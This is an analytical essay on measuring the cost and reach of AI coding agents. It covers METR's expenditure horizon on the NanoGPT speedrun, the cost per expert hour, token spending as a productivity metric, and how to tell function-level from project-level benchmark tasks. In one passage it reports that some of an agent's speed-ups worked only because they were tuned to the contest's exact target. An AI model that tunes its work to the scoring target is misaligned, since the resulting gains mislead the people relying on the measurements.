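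METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate how much work further progress takes, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements. They had spent 142 hours on these for a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours for all the improvements. The model's estimates for those six were too low, so METR corrected its estimates upwards, which gave about 16 hours per 1%.

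At $150 an hour, the 16 hours needed per 1% gain cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The cost varies widely between improvements. One contributor gained 1.3% in five hours, while another improvement took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, about 14 times as many hours per 1%. The estimate leaves out background work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of it across 18 records, or about 28 hours per record, which is more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six improvements.

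METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 version, which trained in 85.56 seconds. The budget covered tokens and computing, and each agent had constant access to 32 GPUs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a final gain of about 1%.

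Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If they make up 80%, halving the price of tokens would cut the total cost by only 10%. The refund bug, by contrast, costs mostly human time because it is cheap to test. METR attributes much of the spending on experiments to its own harness, which gave agents constant access to many processors, so they ran experiments they probably didn't need.

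But the expenditure horizon depends more on how much progress an agent can make than on what that progress costs, so a cheaper harness would barely change it. People would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's total gain of 1.5%. Even if the agent had made that progress for free, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750.

METR also describes a measure of cost saving that better reflects how cheap an agent is. A lab would use the agent until another dollar spent on people would buy as much progress, and then switch to people. If an agent achieved its first 1% for $500, and people would have needed $2,500, the saving at that point would be $2,000. METR considers this measure closer to the agent's economic value but harder to estimate from noisy curves.

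The assumed price of human progress has a large effect on the result:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are four times as expensive as METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples. If they cost $1,000 per 1%, its horizon falls almost to zero and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. The dollar figures are therefore very rough, and the comparison between the two models is also somewhat uncertain.

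The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were worth merging, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. They gave Opus 4.8 a usable gain of about 0.9%, which people would have achieved for $2,250. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent had tuned them to the contest's exact target.

METR lists several other limits:

- The test covers agents working alone, while people assisted by agents might do better than either.
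- Progress has to be fairly smooth, because a rare breakthrough after months of work would make both curves hard to estimate.
- Earlier agents had already made some of the easy improvements to the March version, which probably shortens the horizons.
- OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they trained their models on this contest.

Both leading models in the test now have stronger successors, which may have longer horizons. The measure may eventually stop working, because if an agent's progress no longer slows down more than people's, there is no budget at which people become the better choice.

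### Do longer tasks cost more per expert hour?

A ten-hour task should cost more than a one-hour task, whether an agent or a person does it. The agent becomes less competitive only if its cost per expert hour rises. Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. By a similar calculation, one run at the refund bug costs $2 per expert hour ($1.50 for a task that takes an expert 45 minutes).

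Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how agents' time horizons lengthen with spending. At the most economical point on each curve, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the agents' limits, Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13, and o3's from $40 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks. At $120 an hour, a two-hour attempt costs $240, so an agent that succeeds half the time costs an average of $480 per success, twice the human price.

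Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. He also notes that the chart has few models and that METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older model. If those estimates were several times too high, the most expensive examples would be much less alarming.

His reading of the chart also conflicts with the UK AI Security Institute's results. On his reading, GPT-5's figures imply that a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much, so cost rises with task length to the power of 3.3. The Institute's exponent for the fewest tokens an agent needs is only 0.7 to 1.0, which would keep the cost per expert hour level or reduce it. But the cost on METR's chart, like the Institute's token budgets, is a limit on each run, not the price of one task. A higher limit can lengthen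 the time horizon by letting the agent finish tasks much longer than the horizon. For example, an agent might solve two-hour tasks for $5 each but need a limit of $240 to finish some ten-hour ones. If those successes raise its horizon to two hours, dividing $240 by two gives $120 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour.

Epoch AI replies instead that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's analysis covers only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show how cheap the same work becomes once smaller models catch up. Ord accepts that costs fall over time, but argues that the first agents able to do a certain task may be too expensive to use. Both could be right, but a company deciding whether to use an agent today needs to know the actual cost of runs on its own tasks, not a figure from a chart of limits.

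### Token spending measures use, not output

Companies can easily see what each engineer spends on tokens, and some have treated it as a measure of productivity. Agarwal and colleagues cite a dashboard at Meta where employees competed to be the top token user, and minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. Their JetBrains study, from November 2026, found that an engineer who used twice as many tokens as usual in a week made only about 10% more commits, which makes token spending a poor measure of productivity.

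Engineers also differ in how much they use agents for a similar amount of committed work. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, the engineer at the 90th percentile used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. Token use depended mostly on the person, and the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout the five weeks.

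Up to about two fifths of the tokens were unrelated to the number of commits an engineer made that week. Some may have gone to useful work such as research, planning or prototypes, while others went to attempts that failed, and the token count doesn't distinguish between the two. Weeks with no commits accounted for only 4% of tokens, so most of these unrelated tokens were used in weeks when engineers also committed code.

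Dividing spending by commits doesn't solve the problem, because cost per commit changes with how busy the week was and which model the engineer used. An engineer's token use rises much more slowly than their commits, so a week with twice the usual commits costs about 40% less per commit and makes the engineer look more efficient. After a new model arrived, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with it.

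Extra tokens can be good value even if token use is only weakly linked to output, because the engineer's time costs much more than the tokens. Suppose an engineer earns $4,000 a week and uses $200 of tokens. Doubling the tokens costs another $200. If this caused 10% more output, and output were worth what the engineer is paid, the gain would be $400. The extra tokens would break even at 5% more output, but the study's range for doubled spending is 2% to 25%, so they could also lose money.

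We can't tell from the study which it is, because engineers chose how much to use the agents. A demanding week might increase both token use and commits. JetBrains also builds AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been testing. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies record which task each agent session was for. Companies could then compare spending on similar tasks and check what the work produced, including prototypes that never led to a commit.

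## Do the figures show whether a task is a function or a project?

Comparing spending on similar tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, requires knowing which tasks are similar. A ten-line exercise and a new program can both appear in a log as one task. HumanEval, an early set of 164 Python exercises, has solutions of 5 to 50 lines, according to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. The largest task in SpecBench itself, an operating-system kernel, has a reference solution of about 110,000 lines. These examples cover the range:

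| Scope | Example task | What the solution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Write a function that takes an order's price and discount codes and returns the refund due | One piece of code with a stated input and output |
| Repository fix | Find and fix the refund bug | A small change to existing code, once the agent has found the right place |
| Project | Rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, from its documentation and a working copy | Shared code for reading sequence files, 22 commands that use it, and a build script |

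*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the seqtk task that failed in a way a function-level task can't. The agent wrote the shared code and then assigned the 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It waited for all of them to finish, and the 40-minute limit ran out before it could combine and test their work. The program compiled, but some commands were missing, and it passed only 92 of 440 tests.

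### Twenty long tasks in LongCLI-Bench

Feng and colleagues built LongCLI-Bench, published in February 2026, to test agents on long command-line work. They started with 958 assignments from 108 computer science courses and 50 workflows from research and engineering. They ran the assignments through the agent Codex, inspected the results by hand and dropped assignments that were too easy or too hard to mark consistently. The final 20 tasks involve building software from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code.

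Feng and colleagues compare these tasks with Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Average per task | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LongCLI-Bench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | 0.69 | 104 | 151 |
| Lines of code | 227.7 | Over 15,000 | At least 66 |
| Estimated expert time | 206.7 minutes | Over 1,000 minutes | At least 4.8 |

The two benchmarks differ much less in expert time than in size. A Terminal-Bench task has less than one source file on average, yet would take an expert almost three and a half hours. The file and line counts may also exaggerate the difference in size, because they appear to describe the whole codebase. Fixing a bug in a 15,000-line program might mean changing only a few lines.

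Nine combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times. Their average run times ranged from 8.8 to 30.2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, each passing 10 of 60 runs (16.7%). All of these models now have successors, which would probably do better.

The pass rate is low partly because of how Feng and colleagues chose the tasks. They found that Codex did well on most of the assignments, including many they considered project-level, and they removed the ones that were easy for it. The 16.7% therefore doesn't estimate the share of all projects that an agent could complete. Filtering with Codex may also have put Codex at a disadvantage against Claude Code.

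### Why 100 to 1 is not a speed-up

Dividing 1,000 expert minutes by the agents' average times gives ratios from 33 to 114. Most of the runs in those averages failed, so the ratios don't measure speed-ups.

Counting failed runs doesn't fully correct the comparison. Opus 4.6 took about 105 minutes of running time, including failed runs, for each passing run, which would make it 9.5 times as fast as the expert, who averaged 1,000 minutes per task. But the expert's average covers all 20 tasks, and the agent probably passed the shorter ones. If the tasks in its ten passing runs would take an expert 300 minutes on average, the ratio would be less than 3.

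Feng and colleagues divided each task into steps and measured the share of steps whose tests passed, which shows how far the failed runs got. Opus 4.6 averaged 50.7%, so it often did a good part of the work. It completed every new requirement in 20% of runs, but its pass rate was only 16.7% because in some of those runs it broke something that had worked before.

Feng and colleagues say that most tasks stall before 30% completion. In their own results, 38% to 65% of runs ended below 30%, depending on the agent, with an average of 50%. A pass rate alone would not distinguish these runs from the 5% to 15% that ended between 80% and 100%.

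A step score of 50.7% doesn't mean the agent did 507 minutes of expert work, because the steps may differ in length and the person who finishes the job may have to redo some of them.

Feng and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lay in planning. When a person gave Opus 4.6 a plan without any code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, and its average run fell from 17.6 minutes to 15.4. Planning was apparently a large part of what made these tasks hard. Expert time includes planning but doesn't show how much of the total was spent on it.

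The paper doesn't report token counts, so it's unclear whether the agent worked efficiently in the 8.8-minute runs or gave up early. Feng and colleagues list an "estimated human completion time" for each task, but they don't say who made the estimate or whether anyone was timed. An expert time of 17 hours is at least plausible, because creating a task took them about 40 hours, including the requirements, reference solution and tests.

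### What three attempts add

Opus 4.6 made three attempts at each of 20 tasks. It passed ten of the 60 runs and solved five tasks (25%) at least once. If every run had an independent one-in-six chance of success, it would have been expected to solve 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, of the tasks, which is about eight. If the ten passes had been scattered at random over the 60 runs, they would have fallen on five or fewer tasks only about once in 1,800 times.

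The agent therefore has a good chance of passing a few tasks and little or no chance of passing the rest. In the extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate of 10% with either one attempt or three, so it passed the same two tasks every time and never passed any other.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern on 112 long tasks collected from course projects, open-source development and research code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 28 of them in one attempt and 30 in three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved about 65.

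Huang's results for SWE-bench Verified show repeated failure on the same short tasks, so this pattern is not a reliable sign of project-level work.

### Long functions and quick projects

Expert time measures effort, and a small piece of code can take a lot of effort. METR's modified MD5 task, for example, could take even a specialist an afternoon, but its solution is one self-contained program.

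Routine work can show the opposite pattern. Suppose a company needs 30 simple administration pages for its web shop, each in its own file, with 3,000 lines in total. Writing them by hand might take a developer two days. At ten tokens per line and 60 tokens a second, a model could write the same code in just over eight minutes. A developer who knows a tool that generates such pages might also need only a few minutes.

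A short expert time is therefore good evidence that a task is not a substantial project, but a long expert time doesn't show that it is one, because a hard algorithm in a single file can also take an expert a long time. The number of files can mislead too, because 30 generated files can look like a project even when an expert could produce them quickly. If a benchmark publishes both figures, readers can distinguish both cases from a substantial project.

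### Lines of code and files

Size classes based on lines of code differ so much between benchmarks that their names mean little. Zhao and colleagues call a SpecBench task short if its reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, medium from 10,000 to 25,000, and long above that. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents rebuild Python libraries from a written description, labels anything of 4,000 lines or more hard, so a 5,000-line library would be "hard" there but "short" in SpecBench.

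Within a single benchmark, line counts are more useful. Using the OpenHands harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed an average of 55.3% of the tests for NL2Repo-Bench's easy libraries, 43.0% for the medium ones and 21.4% for the hard ones. Every other model tested also did worse as the libraries got larger.

Zhao and colleagues regard lines of code as only a coarse measure of how long a task is. Some small tasks in SpecBench involve difficult interactions between features, and some large ones divide neatly into modules. In their data, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21) in the gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests.

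The number of files depends partly on who writes the program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asked agents to rebuild 200 existing programs, which had a median of 8,635 lines in 50 files. The models tended to put everything in a single file. The same task would therefore look much smaller if we counted the files in an agent's solution instead of the original, although both programs have to do the same things.

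### Dependencies between parts

A more direct sign of a project is that some parts can't work until others do. Li, Fang and colleagues divide each LoopsBench task into separately testable parts and record which parts depend on which. One part depends on another if, for example, it calls code that the other introduced or changes the same section of a file. The longest chain of parts in a task, each depending on the one before, has a median length of 6 parts across the benchmark.

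These four tasks show how little the other measures reveal about dependencies:

| Task | Files in the repository | Lines in the reference solution | Parts | Dependencies | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query optimizer | 70 | 1,005 | 26 | 41 | 26 |
| Five course assignments | 27 | 4,914 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Course-management website | About 19,800 | 1,116 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Part of the history of the database ClickHouse | About 3,300 | About 511,000 | 817 | 2,121 | 34 |

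The five assignments have almost five times as many lines as the query optimizer, but an agent could do them in any order, and a mistake in one wouldn't affect the others. The optimizer's parts form a single chain, so an early mistake can affect all the later work. The website has by far the most files but needs only about 1,100 new lines.

The number of parts depends on how finely the benchmark's makers divide the work. One LoopsBench task on network simulation has only two parts, averaging 168,000 lines each, so its longest chain is 2 despite the huge amount of code. Chain length is informative only if the parts are reasonably small.

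Li, Fang and colleagues also say the dependencies they recorded are a lower bound, because some connections, such as shared data formats, leave no clear trace in the code. Analyzing dependencies takes much more work than counting lines, which is probably why few benchmarks do it.

### Agent steps

The number of turns an agent takes depends as much on the agent as on the task. On NL2Repo-Bench, where every agent had the same 104 libraries to build, the average ranged from 70 turns for Qwen3-Thinking to 275 for Kimi-K2. GPT-5 averaged 78, mainly because it often stopped to wait for user input when there was no user.

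The range on ProgramBench was even wider. GPT-5 mini averaged 15 model calls and $0.03 per program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09. Someone who saw only the 15 calls might think the task was a small exercise.

Holding the agent fixed makes token counts more informative. Li, Li and colleagues ran the same three agents on samples from five benchmarks. These are the results with sub-agents switched off, in millions of tokens per task:

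| Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Kimi Code with K3 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 71% to 83% |
| RepoZero | 0.89 | 2.42 | 0.82 | 37% to 43% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 2.87 | 6.53 | 2.21 | 35% to 58% |
| ProgramBench | 9.19 | 6.18 | 6.05 | 0% |
| LoopsBench | 11.45 | 15.52 | 11.29 | 7% to 25% |

Each agent used 8 to 15 times as many tokens on the very large tasks in LoopsBench as on the ordinary fixes in SWE-bench Verified. But Codex and Kimi Code used fewer tokens on RepoZero, where they rebuilt software in another programming language, than on SWE-bench Verified. A fix may need only a few lines, but the agent first has to find where they belong, which also takes tokens. Token counts are therefore least useful for mid-sized tasks, where readers are most likely to need help telling a fix from a small project.

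The 40-minute limit also distorts the ProgramBench figures. Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged 39 and 40 minutes per task, so the limit probably cut off most of their runs. They passed less than 2% of the tests, while Codex averaged 23 minutes and passed 53.5%. With more time, the other two would have used more tokens and might have scored much higher.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Benchmarks that ask agents to rebuild whole programs are the clearest examples of project-level work, but few of them publish expert times:

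| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert time | Agent effort per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench, December 2025 | 104 Python libraries | None given | 70 to 275 turns | At most 5 fully correct |
| ProgramBench, May 2026 | 200 programs | None given | $0.03 to $27.09 | None fully correct |
| LoopsBench, August 2026 | 112 long tasks, only some of them whole programs | None given | 1.8 to 9.1 million tokens | At most 25% solved |
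| MirrorCode, 2026 | 25 programs | Weeks to months for the hardest | Up to $2,600 and 19 days in one run | Some solved |

NL2Repo-Bench's result is already out of date. In more recent tests by Li, Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each built 15 of 26 sampled libraries correctly.

Li, Fang and colleagues give LoopsBench an average "time" of 6.6 months. For each task, this is the planned length of a course project, the time between the first and last changes to the code, or the time between the publication of the first and last research papers. It doesn't measure expert time, because several people may have worked on a task during those months, or nobody may have touched it for weeks.

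MirrorCode comes closest to reporting all the relevant figures. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to reproduce a program's output exactly without seeing its source code. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. The best-documented example is gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

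Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reported this result under a headline about AI completing "week long programming tasks". That description is reasonable, but the human time is an estimate of 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast. Even 80 hours is long enough for a sizable project, so the uncertainty affects the speed-up much more than it affects whether the task counts as a project.

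The agent's program also failed one of 2,001 tests, so the task doesn't strictly count as solved under MirrorCode's rules. The model may have seen gotree's public source code during training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for their success, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

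The spending on gotree helps explain why no agent solved a ProgramBench task. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on gotree, compared with an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench. Gotree has almost twice as many lines as ProgramBench's median program. ProgramBench allowed 1,000 steps and six hours, but Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 calls. One likely reason is that ProgramBench hides all its tests, while MirrorCode lets the agent run some of its tests as it works, so it can see that it hasn't finished. Gotree is one of MirrorCode's successes, so the comparison doesn't show that $251 would be enough for a typical program.

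Building a whole repository also seems to require some skills that fixing issues doesn't. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) reports that training a small open model on issue fixes raised its NL2Repo-Bench score from 4.3% to 18.3%. The gain shows that the two tasks overlap considerably, though the paper describes the transfer as limited. Good results on issue fixes are some evidence that an agent can build a whole repository, but not enough to predict how well it will do.

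### When to call a task project-level

The label should depend mainly on how a task's parts fit together, with expert time as a check on its size. A benchmark maker could call a task project-level if it meets all of these conditions:

- The reference solution has at least five separately testable parts, none of them so large that it should obviously be divided further.
- At least three of the parts form a chain in which each depends on the one before.
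- The tests check that the parts work together.
- An expert would need at least a working day.

The exact cutoffs are arbitrary, but publishing the underlying numbers would let readers choose their own. The number of lines written or changed in the reference solution should be published with them, because it shows how large the project is. Agent time and tokens should be published too, but they shouldn't decide the label, since they depend on the agent and its limits.

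Here is how the rule applies to three tasks already described:

| | Modified MD5 | Five course assignments | Rebuilding seqtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1 | 5 | Shared code, 22 commands and the combined program |
| Longest chain | 1 | 1 | 3: shared code, a command, the combined program |
| Do the parts have to work together? | There is only one | No | Yes |
| Expert time | An afternoon for a specialist, possibly never for others | Not published | Not published, but probably more than a day |
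| Label | Function-level, and very hard | Five separate tasks | Probably project-level |

The MD5 task could look like a project if judged only by expert time, and so could the five assignments if judged only by their nearly 5,000 lines of code. The label for seqtk is less certain because it relies on a guess about expert time. An agent's 40-minute run can't replace that guess, since it ended at the limit with most of the tests failing. A benchmark maker could settle the question by asking a developer to spend one working day on the task. If the program still wasn't finished, seqtk would meet the last condition, even without a full timed baseline.
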